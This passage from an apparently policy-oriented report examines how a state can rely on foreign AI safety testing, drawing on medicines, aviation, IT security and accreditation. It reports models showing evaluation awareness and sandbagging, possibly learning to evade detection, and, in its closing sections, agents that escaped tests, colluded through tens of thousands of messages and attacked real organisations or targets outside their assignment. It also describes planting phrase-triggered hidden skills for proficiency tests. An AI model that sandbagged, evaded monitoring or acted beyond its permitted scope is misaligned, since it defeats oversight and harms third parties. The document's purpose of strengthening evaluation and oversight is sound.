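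The choice of harness, the software that connects a model to a test, can also change the result. ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the model's best score with each of two harnesses in September 2026. Astra scored 62.7 percent with the standard harness, which treats every developer's models alike and lets them carry forward only the notes they choose to keep. It scored 99.9 percent with a harness that also preserved its hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations, using features OpenAI had designed for this. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already described a similar jump for GPT-5.6 Sol. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says that news coverage, including its own, compared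 Astra's 99.9 percent with 7.8 percent for Sol, although Sol's score came from the standard harness.

METR measured how long a software task the model could manage, and ARC Prize measured how well it learned unfamiliar games. Neither is a safety test, but a test of whether a model can break into a computer network also needs a harness and scoring rules. B should probably ask for two kinds of score. To compare two models, it needs scores from the same set-up, and to find out what an attacker could do, it needs the score from the best set-up an attacker could plausibly build.

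### What if the model behaves differently during a test?

A model may pick up signs that it is being tested and act differently as a result, which researchers call evaluation awareness. In the English part of the agent exercise, Seah and colleagues found that the agent appeared to realise its surroundings were simulated in at least two of 156 tasks for one model (about 1 percent) and five for the other (about 3 percent). These counts include only cases where the agent revealed this in writing. NAAIMES cautions that a model may be aware of a test without mentioning it, and that measuring this is still an open research problem. More recently, METR reported that GPT-5.6 Sol showed substantial situational awareness and reasoned about the test environment.

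A model's awareness that it is being tested can make it look more or less dangerous than it is. One agent in the joint exercise complied with a request to invent an identity and apply for an American social security number, while remarking that people should use such simulations responsibly. It might have refused if it had believed the situation was real, in which case the test made it look more dangerous than it was. The greater risk to B is a model that behaves well only while it is being tested, because the test would make it look safer than it is.

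A model might also deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. It could give wrong answers about pathogens to avoid restrictions, or because somebody trained it to fail. UK AISI mentioned concern that people might manipulate systems to fail particular tests. A host state that wanted to deceive B could order a developer to do this. Fine-tuning the model on similar tasks may reveal a hidden ability, so a tester who could fine-tune the model offers B better evidence than one who could only ask it questions.

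METR took some comfort from catching GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaving, because the misbehaviour was fairly open and OpenAI had shared incidents of its own. If a future model misbehaved much less, METR might become more worried, because the model could have learned to evade detection. METR thinks that traditional tests before release can't settle whether it has, and that evaluators would need deep access to the developer's internal systems. If a tester without that access finds no misbehaviour, B therefore has little means of telling whether the model behaves well or has learned to evade detection.

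A pass is weaker evidence than a failure. If the logs show a model breaking into a test network, it has the ability. If it doesn't break in, it may lack the ability, but the tester may also have written poor instructions, or the model may have deliberately held back (sandbagging). Suppose B thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a model has a dangerous ability. The test detects the ability 70 percent of the time when it is present and raises a false alarm 2 percent of the time when it isn't. A failure would raise B's estimate to about 94 percent, while a pass would lower it only to about 12 percent. If sandbagging halved the test's chance of detecting the ability, a pass would lower the estimate only to about 22 percent.

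### Can B rely on questions it isn't allowed to see?

Testers keep questions secret partly so that developers can't train models on the answers, but B can't judge the quality of questions it hasn't seen. A set of biology questions might test skills that matter for making a weapon or just what any student could find in a textbook. In February 2026, UK AISI listed open questions raised by Network members and the industry, including how much evaluators should share.

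Testers can partly address the risk that a model has trained on the test questions by publishing some and holding back the rest. A model that does much better on the published questions has probably seen them, or something like them, in training. It isn't clear how many to hold back. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* argues that developers can use published questions to generate many similar ones for training, so only withholding a large proportion will reduce the risk substantially. If the model runs on the developer's servers, the developer receives the unpublished questions too, so the tester also needs an assurance that it won't keep them.

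A tester can show B questions that it keeps secret from the public. The Canadian guidance allows evaluators to share more with trusted bodies, such as governments and members of the Network, than with the public. B could send a specialist to read the questions in a secure room. If the tester publishes a hash of its question file before the test, the specialist can later confirm that nobody has swapped the file for a better one. A government that the tester doesn't trust would get only a description of how experts wrote and checked the questions, perhaps with some invented examples.

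Agreed protocols make it harder for a tester to choose a flattering method after seeing the results. The institutes in the pilot exercise discussed writing down their plans in advance, along with rules for reporting negative results. B and the tester could agree on the harness, the number of attempts and the treatment of cheating before testing starts. This makes scores easier to compare but doesn't guarantee that they are meaningful. METR had a standard rule for cheating but still couldn't get a figure for GPT-5.6 Sol that it trusted.

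If B cannot get access to the model, raw logs are probably the most valuable thing it can request. The institutes in the pilot used them to find out why their maths scores differed. Logs can also reveal cheating, mistakes by automated graders, and refusals that the tester counted as inability. NAAIMES advises testers to keep every input and output, the record of the grading, and details of the model version and settings. However, logs of a biology test may contain dangerous answers, so B might have to read them under supervision. Logs also contain more text than a small team can read, and people need to check the work of software that searches them for cheating. If B suspects the tester of fraud, it has to consider that the logs could be false too.

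B can also ask a second team to repeat the test. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, suggests concentrating on results that are surprising, important for safety or close to a threshold. It notes that the second team may need a nearly identical version of the model and full documentation of the original procedure, which are often hard to obtain. The Forum's members are the companies that would have to provide these things, so they could remove part of the difficulty themselves. Models don't always respond the same way twice, so a small difference between the teams' scores wouldn't mean that either had made a mistake.

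### What should the report contain?

The Canadian guidance recommends that any evaluation report cover at least its purpose, the method, the model and its settings, the limitations, and any conflicts of interest. It also recommends confidence intervals in almost all cases. If a model gets 83 of 100 questions right, the 95 percent interval runs from about 74 to 89 percent, so a rival that gets 87 right may be no better. Perfect results need the same care, because a model that gives harmful answers 3 percent of the time still has about a 5 percent chance of giving none in 100 independent trials (0.97^100). With millions of users, that 3 percent would matter a great deal.

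A relying state needs somewhat more than the Canadian minimum, because it wasn't there and may have no way to question the developer. A report that omits some of the items below can still alert B to a dangerous ability, but it is a poor basis for clearing a model. At a minimum, the report should give:

- the risk that the test examined, and the result that the tester had decided in advance would count as a failure;
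- the exact version of the model, with a hash of the weights if possible, and the safeguards, hidden instructions and tools that came with it;
- any known differences between that version and the one on sale in B;
- the tester's access and working time, and whether the safeguards were on;
- the elicitation methods that the tester tried, and the kind of attacker it was imitating;
- the questions, or an account of how experts wrote and checked them, with their number and languages;
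- the harness, the number of attempts, the scoring rules, and how often human graders agreed with automated ones;
- the results with confidence intervals, and how they change under other reasonable scoring rules;
- any signs of cheating, sandbagging or evaluation awareness, and how the tester dealt with them;
- who paid for the test, who could change the report, and what they removed;
- the terms on which B can read the logs or have someone repeat the test.

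## How do regulators in other fields come to accept foreign inspections?

Regulators usually examine foreign inspectors before agreeing to accept their results. Written arrangements in medicines, aviation and IT security set out how regulators do this, what information they exchange and when they can refuse a result. Some of these arrangements took years to put into practice, and the one in aviation didn't prevent two fatal crashes.

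### Medicines: inspecting the inspectors

Drug factories must follow good manufacturing practice, a set of rules on ingredients, equipment, hygiene and records that helps keep each batch pure and at the right strength. In 1998 the United States and the European Union agreed to recognise each other's factory inspections, but they never fully carried out the plan. The US medicines regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), reports in *U.S.-EU Mutual Recognition Agreement* (2023) that both sides sometimes inspected the same factory in the same year, even if it had a strong record. In 2017 the two sides adopted a more detailed text, which the US Trade Representative publishes as the *United States – European Union Amended Sectoral Annex*.

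The FDA assessed each national authority separately, because EU law leaves member states some discretion over how they inspect. An authority needed the legal power to inspect, enough resources, trained inspectors and a proper way of handling conflicts of interest. It also had to evaluate risks, monitor drug factories and be able to protect the public from bad drugs, though its procedures didn't have to match the FDA's.

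EU auditors examined the national authority first, while FDA staff observed. The auditors assessed it against a list of 78 indicators and watched its inspectors at work in a factory. The authority then sent the FDA the audit report, four of its own inspection reports, and the training files of the inspectors who had carried out those inspections. It also sent its procedures, a list of its factories and a signed questionnaire on conflicts of interest. Once the FDA had translations of everything, it had 70 days to decide. If it rejected an authority, it had to explain why in enough detail for the authority to correct the problem.

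FDA staff began observing these audits in 2014. The EU approved the FDA in June 2017, according to the European Medicines Agency's *Questions & Answers on the impact of Mutual Recognition Agreement* (2026). The annex's main provisions took effect that November, when the FDA had recognised the required minimum of eight European authorities. The FDA recognised the last authority, Slovakia's, on 11 July 2019. The annex would have expired four days later if the FDA had left any properly documented assessment unfinished.

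A deadline like that could tempt an assessor to approve a doubtful case, but the FDA could also recognise an authority for only part of its work. In 2023, the FDA's *Mutual Recognition Agreements (MRA)* still listed Slovakia's authority as recognised only for chemically made ingredients of oral drugs, and only from factories that made a single product. The FDA's recognition of Malta's authority excluded sterile drugs, among others.

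Under the annex, accepting a report means relying on its factual findings. If a French inspector reports that a machine was contaminated, the FDA can treat that as fact and still decide for itself what to do. State B could treat the scores from a foreign AI test in the same way.

An authority must hand over an inspection report within 30 days of a request. Each side can also ask the other to conduct a new inspection, and an alert system carries urgent warnings about defective or counterfeit drugs. Inspection reports contain trade secrets, so the FDA needed legal authority to share them, which Congress provided in 2012. The FDA can now send some trade secrets abroad without the manufacturer's written consent if it has certified that the foreign government can protect them and that government has committed in writing to do so.

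The agreement excludes human blood, plasma, tissues and organs. The annex required the two sides to consider by July 2022 whether to add human vaccines and medicines made from plasma. The FDA then postponed the question to July 2025, and EMA still listed both groups as outside the agreement in June 2026. The agreement has covered most veterinary medicines since 2023, but the FDA didn't finish assessing the European authorities responsible for them until May 2026.

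Recognition also works mainly for routine inspections of factories whose products are already on sale. Under the annex, either side can ask the other for an inspection before it decides whether to approve a new drug, but the *Annual Inspection Survey* by EFPIA, Europe's pharmaceutical industry association, found no evidence in 2019 data that the FDA generally accepted EU inspections at that stage. A safety test of an AI model before release is more like an inspection before approval than a routine visit, so the part of the medicines agreement that works best may be the least relevant to AI testing.

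Each side can refuse a particular report, for example because the report contains inconsistencies or a product on sale proves defective, but must give its reasons. Each side can also inspect a factory itself. Under the annex, these inspections are meant to be exceptional, and the local authority can join them.

If one side loses all confidence in an authority, it can suspend recognition, but it must justify this in writing. It then no longer has to accept that authority's new reports, though it continues to accept older ones unless it decides otherwise for health or safety reasons. The suspension lasts until the two sides lift it or the authority passes a new assessment. To stay recognised, each European authority must undergo an audit every five to six years, which FDA staff can observe.

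The agreement has spared the FDA some inspections in the EU. *Measuring the Impact of the Pharmaceutical Annex*, by FDA official Abdoo (2019), reports that the agency had deferred 157 inspections there by December 2019 after reviewing information from European authorities. The FDA also said that reliance had cut its routine EU inspections by 25 percent that year, according to RAPS's *FDA's OPQ, OCP tout 2019 highlights in new reports*.

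Later figures are harder to interpret. The *Annual Report on Inspections of Establishments* shows that the FDA recognised 368 routine foreign inspections of factories in the EU in the 2025 financial year, more than double the 177 in its *Inspections of Establishments* for 2024. The FDA's own routine inspections there fell only from 207 to 199, but this count includes medical device factories, which the agreement doesn't cover. Staffing also affects the numbers. *Drug Safety* (2024), by the American government's audit office, GAO, reports that the FDA carried out 36 percent fewer drug inspections in 2023 than in 2019, partly because it had less investigator capacity.

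None of these figures shows whether the European inspections were as good as the American ones they replaced. Abdoo mentions that a National Academies committee studied similar agreements around the world and found surprisingly little data on their successes and challenges.

### Aviation: what the Boeing 737 MAX taught other authorities

Before an airliner can carry passengers, an aviation authority must certify that its design meets safety rules. Since May 2011, an agreement between the United States and the EU has limited how much of this work each side repeats. When the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies an American design, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) validates it by examining selected issues in detail and relying on the FAA for much of the rest. The FAA does the same with European designs.

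EASA validated the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. According to EASA's *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021), its team had focused on differences between European and American rules and on the main new features that others had pointed out, such as the engines and cockpit displays. Nobody had adequately pointed out that the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) was new or critical. MCAS was software that could automatically push the aircraft's nose down, and it relied on a single sensor. After false sensor readings, it contributed to the crashes of a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, which killed 346 people in total.

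EASA also relied on the FAA between the crashes. On 7 November 2018 the FAA issued an emergency directive that gave pilots a procedure to follow but left the software in place, and EASA endorsed it the same day. After the second crash, other authorities didn't wait for the FAA. China grounded the aircraft on 11 March 2019, EASA on 12 March and the United States on 13 March.

The FAA then asked a team from its own staff, NASA and nine other aviation authorities to review how it had certified the flight controls. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) found that the FAA had delegated a high percentage of the approvals to Boeing employees authorised to act on its behalf. The team heard of signs that some of these employees were under undue pressure. The FAA didn't know enough about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's plans for certifying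 it were adequate, and the FAA office that supervised Boeing may have had too few specialists. MCAS also became much more aggressive during development, but some of the certification documents didn't reflect the change.

EASA was therefore relying on the FAA while the FAA was relying on Boeing, and neither authority had complete information about MCAS. A larger European team might not have helped if it had looked only at the features that others pointed out. An AI developer could cause the same problem by describing a new model as a minor update. Even an honest developer might leave something out, because training can give a model abilities that nobody intended or noticed. State B should probably test a few things that neither the developer nor the foreign tester has flagged.

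The joint review found another problem that could arise with AI. The FAA had correctly followed its rule for modified aircraft, which lets a manufacturer skip reassessing the parts of an old design that a change doesn't affect. The rule worked well for separate changes but didn't adequately address their combined effects. If a developer adds web search, a longer memory and access to a customer's files to an approved model, each addition might pass a narrow review while the combination creates a new risk.

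EASA investigated the 737 MAX itself for more than 20 months before letting it return to service in January 2021. Its pilots tested the aircraft in the air and in simulators. The agency "did not rely on others to do this for us", according to its director, Patrick Ky, in AIN's *EASA Clears Boeing 737 Max for Return to Service* (2021). Some simulations gave results that differed from those in Boeing's documents. EASA also found that some wiring for the tail controls broke the rules on physical separation, even though during the original validation it had looked at how Boeing applied the wiring rules.

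Ky told the European Parliament that EASA had been reducing its involvement in FAA-approved projects and had now stopped this trend. Air Freight News reports that the closer scrutiny would also apply to aircraft developed in Canada and Brazil. But even in the 737 MAX investigation, EASA still relied on other authorities' tests for one type of failure, because the pandemic had restricted its access to Boeing's simulator.

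The FAA has a separate programme, the International Aviation Safety Assessment, for countries whose airlines want to fly to the United States. It began in 1992 and rates a country's aviation authority rather than its airlines. An FAA team checks whether the authority meets the standards of the International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency. The team looks at the country's aviation laws, its inspectors' qualifications, and how it licenses airlines, monitors them and deals with safety problems.

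A country that falls short goes into Category 2. Its airlines can keep their existing flights to the United States but can't add new ones, and American airlines can't sell seats on those flights under their own flight numbers. Mexico was in Category 2 from May 2021 to September 2023, so all its airlines faced these limits, even those with good safety records. The restrictions gave the airlines a reason to press their government for better oversight. State B could similarly rate State A's whole system for overseeing AI developers. Some proposals for an international AI organisation borrow this approach from aviation.

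### IT security: how much assurance will other countries recognise?

IT security is the closest of the three fields to AI, because its evaluators test software that can change after they finish. The Common Criteria are an international standard for describing and evaluating the security of products such as firewalls, operating systems and smart cards. The manufacturer writes a document that identifies the product version and states what security it offers. A licensed laboratory tests these claims using a shared manual. A national certification body then reviews the laboratory's work and issues a certificate.

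Members of the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement recognise each other's certificates. Some members issue certificates and others only use them, so countries without laboratories can also join. Before a country can issue certificates that the others will recognise, experts from other members follow one of its certifications and check that it applies the standard as they do. Members repeat these peer assessments about every five years.

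The arrangement limits the level of assurance that members must recognise. The standard has seven levels, and members used to recognise certificates up to level 4. When they rewrote the arrangement in 2014, they lowered the general limit to level 2. They still recognise certificates up to level 4 if the evaluation follows a collaborative protection profile, a detailed set of requirements and test methods that governments, laboratories and industry write together for one type of product. Members wanted results that different laboratories could reproduce and buyers could compare.

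At level 2, evaluators don't have to read the product's source code, and they consider only attackers with basic skills and resources. A member can therefore decide for itself whether to trust a foreign laboratory's claim that a product would resist a more capable attacker, unless the laboratory used a shared profile. Members can also refuse to recognise a certificate for a product that will protect classified information. A smaller group of European countries recognised higher-level certificates for smart cards and similar products, for which they had agreed more demanding methods.

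If AI followed the same pattern, governments would accept foreign results from routine tests first and from tests for the most dangerous abilities last. They probably need the most help with those last tests, since few have the experts to run them. A shared profile for AI could specify the questions, harness, number of attempts and scoring rules for testing one risk. But Common Criteria profiles can take years to write, and an AI test may be out of date by then.

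A Common Criteria certificate also confirms only that one version of a product met the stated claims in the stated conditions, which is less than a buyer might assume. Microsoft's Windows 2000 received a level 4 certificate in October 2002, and in August 2003 the Blaster worm spread through a flaw in the operating system.

When a manufacturer changes a certified product, it has to analyse how the change affects security. If the change is minor, the certification body can extend the certificate without a full evaluation, but a major change requires evaluating the product again. AI developers could submit a similar analysis after fine-tuning a model, but nobody can reliably tell from the changed weights whether the effect on safety is minor, so they would usually need to repeat some tests.

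### Could AI testing meet the same conditions?

Recognition of foreign inspections in these fields depends on comparable rules, evidence that the foreign inspectors are competent, open exchange of reports, and a way to suspend recognition. AI testing falls short on all four.

Rules for AI differ more between countries than rules for drug factories do, and many countries have no AI rules. Under the medicines annex, each side accepts the other's factual findings but makes its own decisions, so a similar AI agreement wouldn't need a common definition of acceptable risk. It would still need a common way to measure, because institutes that choose their own settings can get very different scores from the same model. Governments could start by recognising a few automated tests whose settings they had all agreed in advance. They could leave out tests that depend heavily on expert judgement, much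 as the FDA recognised Slovakia's inspectors only for simpler work.

The FDA's way of checking competence would transfer fairly easily to AI. State B could send staff to watch a foreign institute test a model, read four of its earlier reports with the logs, and ask about the training and financial interests of the people who wrote them. The assessment might take a year or two and still be useful after the models from that period had all left the market, since B would be judging the institute rather than a model. An audit every five or six years would be too infrequent for AI because the methods change so quickly. A well-run institute can also miss a dangerous ability that nobody yet knows how to draw out, and an audit of its procedures wouldn't reveal that.

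Exchanging reports may be harder to arrange because it depends on the host state. The annex requires European drug inspectors to send their reports to the FDA, but a foreign AI institute generally has no such duty to B, and its contract with the developer may forbid sharing them. The host state could pass a law like the American one of 2012, allowing testers to share confidential findings with approved governments without the developer's consent. B would have to show that it could keep the findings secret. A small country might find this difficult if the report contained instructions for making a pathogen, and might have to settle for reading the report on the tester's premises.

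B could write a right to stop accepting foreign tests into any agreement, but it would also need an alternative to them. The FDA can send its own inspectors to Europe, and EASA had test pilots who could fly the 737 MAX. If a country with no testers of its own stopped accepting foreign AI tests, it would have to ban the model or leave it on sale unchecked. Even a small national team that could repeat a few tests would give it more choice.

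A country's threat to suspend recognition is stronger when its market is large. The United States can put pressure on Mexico because Mexican airlines want to fly to US airports, but an AI developer might hardly notice losing its customers in a small country. Several small countries could agree to suspend recognition together.

Good relations between governments also make recognition easier. The FDA has recognition agreements with the EU, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, but not with China, even though more drug and device factories register with it from China than from the EU. In the 2025 financial year, the FDA carried out its own inspections of 218 establishments in China and recognised no foreign inspections there. No country is known to give foreign inspectors comparable access to its AI data centres.

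## What must a testing body show before its reports are accepted abroad?

The FDA took several years to examine Europe's drug inspectorates one by one, and no government could do the same for every foreign laboratory whose reports it receives. Most governments rely on accreditation instead. A national accreditor examines the laboratory, accreditors from other countries examine the national accreditor, and a government abroad can then accept the laboratory's reports without visiting it. Regulators use this system for tests of toys, steel and drinking water. AI safety testing isn't part of this system yet, mainly because there is no agreed way to tell a good AI tester from a bad one.

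### How accreditation crosses borders

Suppose a laboratory in State A measures lead in the paint on toys, and a shop in State B wants to import the toys. The laboratory applies to A's accreditor, whose assessors read its procedures, question its staff and watch them carry out tests. If the assessors are satisfied, the accreditor publishes a list, called the scope, of the tests the laboratory is competent to do. An official in B should read the scope first, because a laboratory that is good at finding lead in paint may be unable to test fish for mercury.

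B also needs a reason to trust A's accreditor. Accreditors therefore examine each other, mostly through regional groups such as APAC, which covers Asia and the Pacific. A team from several countries checks the accreditor's files and joins some of its laboratory visits. Accreditors that pass can join an international arrangement whose members treat each other's accreditations as equivalent to their own.

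ILAC used to run such arrangements for laboratories and inspection bodies, and IAF ran them for bodies that issue certificates. The two voted to merge in 2019, according to ANAB's *The Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated*, and the new organisation of that name took over on 1 January 2026. Its single arrangement covers everything the earlier two did (IAF, 2026). National accreditors had to apply to join, and SAC, Singapore's accreditor, was among those that became full members.

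The arrangement binds accreditors, so a regulator in B can still reject the laboratory's report unless B's own law or a trade agreement requires it to accept. The summary of the principle by UKAS, the British accreditor, as "accredited once, accepted everywhere" is therefore a little optimistic.

### What do the standards require?

Accreditors work from standards written by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). The standard for laboratories, ISO/IEC 17025, requires a laboratory to decide what skills each job needs, keep training records, and authorise particular people to do particular tests. The laboratory must also keep looking for threats to its impartiality, such as pressure from an owner or a large client, and show how it deals with them.

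Much of the standard concerns measurement. To calibrate a scale, the laboratory puts a 100-gram reference weight on it and, if the scale reads 100.3, corrects for the error. The reference weight also needs checking against a more accurate one, and so on up to a national standard and the international definition of the kilogram. A measurement is traceable when records document every step and the uncertainty it adds. Traceability lets B compare a figure from A with one from its own laboratories. ILAC worked on this with the body that oversees the international system of units, and BIPM's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated* lists their 2005 joint statement on improving the worldwide acceptance of measurements.

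The laboratory's records must be detailed enough for someone to repeat the test under conditions close to the original. They must include the original observations, the date and the people responsible. Any later correction must leave the first version readable. The laboratory should also take part in comparisons with other laboratories where suitable ones exist.

ISO/IEC 17020 covers inspection bodies, which examine things like lifts and pressure vessels. Inspectors rely more on professional judgement, which can't be calibrated like a measuring instrument, so the standard puts more emphasis on qualifications, experience and observing inspectors at work. It also bars inspection bodies from paying inspectors in a way that influences the results. The 2012 edition distinguishes inspection bodies that are independent of everyone involved from those that belong to a manufacturer and inspect only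 for their parent company. A developer's internal safety team would resemble the second kind at best.

Some AI tests, such as a fixed set of questions with automated marking, are close to laboratory measurements. Others depend on judgement, as inspections do, for example when an expert spends two weeks trying to get past a model's safeguards.

Accreditors have their own standard, ISO/IEC 17011. An accreditor may not offer the services it accredits, and the assessors who visited a laboratory can't also make the final decision. Accreditation lasts at most five years before a full reassessment. Visits are normally no more than two years apart, though even that may be too long for AI testers. The accreditor can suspend or withdraw accreditation, or remove some tests from its scope.

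### A stricter model: the chemical weapons laboratories

Sometimes a government needs to know that a laboratory can find what it is looking for, as well as that it follows good procedures. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty banning these weapons, requires evidence of both. If its inspectors send samples away for analysis, at least two designated laboratories must examine them. To be designated, a laboratory must be accredited for this kind of work and pass regular proficiency tests.

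The OPCW normally holds these tests twice a year. One laboratory prepares the samples, typically soil, water or another material containing traces of weapons-related chemicals. It may add harmless chemicals that make the search harder. The participants don't know what is in the samples. They have about two weeks to identify the relevant chemicals and support each identification with data. A different laboratory evaluates their reports.

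A participant that finds every relevant chemical gets an A, and one that misses a single chemical gets a B. Grades fall further with more misses. A participant that reports a relevant chemical that isn't there fails the test, because in a real case that mistake could lead to a false accusation against a country.

To be designated by the OPCW, a laboratory needs three As, or two As and a B, in three consecutive tests. It must then take a test at least once a year and keep its latest three results at that level. If it falls short, the OPCW can suspend its designation and stop sending it samples until its results recover. Losing its accreditation also puts its designation at risk.

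This rule separates good laboratories from mediocre ones fairly quickly. A laboratory with a 95 percent chance of an A in each test and a 4 percent chance of a B will meet the standard over three tests about 97 percent of the time. With a 70 percent chance of an A and a 20 percent chance of a B, it will do so only about 64 percent of the time (0.7^3 + 3 × 0.7^2 × 0.2), and it has to keep taking the tests. However, participants know when they are being tested and can assign their best chemists, so the results may be better than their routine work.

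### What do the AI standards cover?

The closest ISO standard for AI certifiers is ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025. It applies to bodies that certify a company's AI management system, meaning its policies, responsibilities and procedures for managing AI risks. Their auditors must understand both AI and auditing, but they don't have to test models. A certifier could therefore meet the standard without ever having tested whether a model can help someone make a pathogen.

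AEF-1 is more relevant to safety tests. The AI Evaluator Forum, which Transluce describes as a network of independent evaluation organisations (*AI Evaluator Forum*), published it in December 2025. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) summarises its minimum conditions. Evaluators must be able to ask the model any question and, ideally, examine its internal workings. They need enough computing power to explore and repeat tests, enough time to be thorough, and control over what they test, how they test it and how they present the results. They must also be open about their methods.

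These conditions make it harder for a developer to get a flattering report by restricting the tester. But they apply to a particular evaluation and don't establish that the evaluators are competent. A team could have a month, full access and freedom to publish, and still miss a dangerous ability because it wrote poor instructions. Established testers, including METR's staff (METR, 2025), also contributed to the standard, and Adan and colleagues argue that such standards come mostly from organisations that already have the resources to meet them.

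Many testers don't have those resources. Adan and colleagues found that in each of the International Network's three joint testing exercises, the institutes that led the exercise also ran the models. Kenya's institute wrote tasks on fraud and phishing for the exercise on agents and prepared material in Kiswahili, but there is no public record of it running a model. It may have run one that nobody reported, or it may have chosen to specialise. Either way, B can't tell from the exercise whether the institute could conduct a test on its own, just as an accreditation body couldn't accredit a chemistry laboratory for designing experiments that another laboratory carried out.

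Europe is still working out what to require. The EU's code of practice calls for qualified independent evaluators, but in June 2026 the AI Office was inviting experts to a workshop on what "qualified" and "independent" should mean (European Commission, *Call for participants*, 2026). A European technical report, iTeh Standards' *Artificial Intelligence Conformity Assessment*, refers to ISO/IEC 17020, 17025 and 17011, and lists measurement among the technical challenges.

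Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme for AI auditors, with several tiers and endorsements for particular specialisms. This seems a sensible use of scopes. The Frontier Model Forum points out that testers need cybersecurity specialists for cyber risks and biologists for biological ones, and that very few organisations have enough of both. B might accept a firm's reports on hacking but not its reports on pathogens.

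### Why can't testers calibrate?

Testers have no reference standard for dangerous abilities as they do for mass. If a model scores 40 percent on a set of hacking tasks, a tester can't check that result against a higher standard and find that the correct score was 43. The score also depends on the questions and the harness. Once most leading models answer nearly all the questions correctly, the set no longer distinguishes between them.

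NIST, the American standards agency, has planned a draft standard on AI testing that avoids prescribing methods because they are changing so fast. Without an agreed method, an accreditor can check a laboratory's work only against the laboratory's own method.

ISO/IEC 17025 allows for measurements that nobody can trace to the international units. A laboratory may then use a reference material with well-established properties, or a method that everyone concerned has agreed on. AI testers could similarly choose an open-weight model as a reference, keep a fixed copy of it, and have every new testing body run the same questions on it. A body whose score differed from everyone else's would have to find out why, as the Singaporean, British and American institutes did with their maths scores in 2024. This would catch many set-up mistakes, but not a mistake that every tester made.

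Software that marks answers needs to be checked. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends having people mark a representative sample and comparing their marks with the software's. It also warns that automated marking can tempt testers to measure whatever is easy for software to score. An accreditor could ask for the comparison with human marks in each language the tester works in.

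### What would a proficiency test for AI testers look like?

Only the organisers know what is in the samples that the chemical weapons laboratories analyse. Organisers could test AI testing bodies in the same way by planting abilities in some models and not in others. They would take several copies of an open-weight model and fine-tune some of them to acquire a harmless stand-in for a dangerous skill, such as programming in an invented language. They could train these copies to hide the skill unless a request contained a certain phrase. The other copies would get different training of about the same length. Each testing body would then have to say which models had the skill.

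Researchers have already tested whether investigators can find problems deliberately planted in a model. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, trained a model to pursue a goal that they kept from four teams of investigators. Three teams discovered it. The fourth, which could question the model but had no access to its weights or training data, did not. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues had one team prepare five models, some of which deliberately performed badly under certain conditions. The opposing team couldn't reliably identify them. Extra training often restored the hidden performance, but it sometimes also improved models that weren't hiding anything, so they could be mistaken for ones that were.

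A proficiency test would need to count false alarms as well as misses. The OPCW's rule that one false alarm means failure is probably too harsh for AI, where missing a dangerous ability may do more damage than delaying a safe model. A relying state could ask for both error rates and decide for itself what rates to accept. The test would also need a fair number of models, because a testing body that tossed a coin for each one would get three out of three right one time in eight, but ten out of ten only about one time in a thousand.

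The organisers of a proficiency test would have to be independent of the testing bodies and replace the models each time, since participants would learn what to look for in the old ones. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a NIST programme in which developers submit models for evaluation on data that nobody could have used in training. That programme tests models rather than testers, but a proficiency test would need a similar way to keep its contents secret.

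Even a perfect result would show only that a tester can find the kinds of abilities somebody thought to plant. An ability that a model picked up during its original training might be harder or easier to draw out than one added afterwards. Still, a relying state would learn more from a tester's record of passed and failed tests than from a description of its procedures.

### Models that got out of their tests

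Several developers had trouble in 2026 keeping models inside their tests, a more basic task than finding dangerous abilities. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models, Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal one, had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations. Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* that the incidents went back to April and that a malicious software package from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. Meta and Google have also disclosed that their models reached real organisations during misconfigured tests.

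OpenAI had a larger accident in the same month. During a cybersecurity evaluation, its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seem to have been trying mainly to understand how the evaluation was scored.

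Anthropic afterwards halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks. Both are among the world's best-resourced AI developers, so a small testing body's assurance that it has isolated a model shouldn't count for much without evidence.

An escape also spoils the test. If a tester believes that a model is attacking a practice network but some of the targets are real, the tester will misread the results, and the records may not cover what happened outside the test environment.

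UK AISI has shown that testers can study the same behaviour without putting anyone at risk. It tested GPT-6 Astra in a full simulation, with OpenAI's cybersecurity filters switched off. In 29.2 percent of runs, the model completed an attack, unasked, on targets outside its assignment, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol was 6.3 percent. A tester therefore can't contain such a model just by telling it which targets are off limits.

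### What should containment and clearance standards require?

No widely accepted standard tells a relying state whether a testing body can contain a model. The International Network's guidance for outside testers leaves out the configuration of sandboxes, the closed environments in which agents run, and refers readers to other documents. The accidents suggest several things that an accreditor should ask for:

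- Somebody outside the test team confirms before each test that the model can't reach the internet or another organisation's systems, and records how they confirmed it.
- Any outside connection needs specific approval, and every target belongs to the tester or to someone who has agreed in writing.
- People or software watch the test while it runs, and can stop it without asking the developer.
- The tester keeps its logs where the model can't read or change them.
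- If a contractor builds the test environment, the testing body still answers for it.
- After an escape, the testing body tells the affected organisations, its accreditor and any relying state by a fixed deadline, and stops similar tests until someone else has checked the repair.

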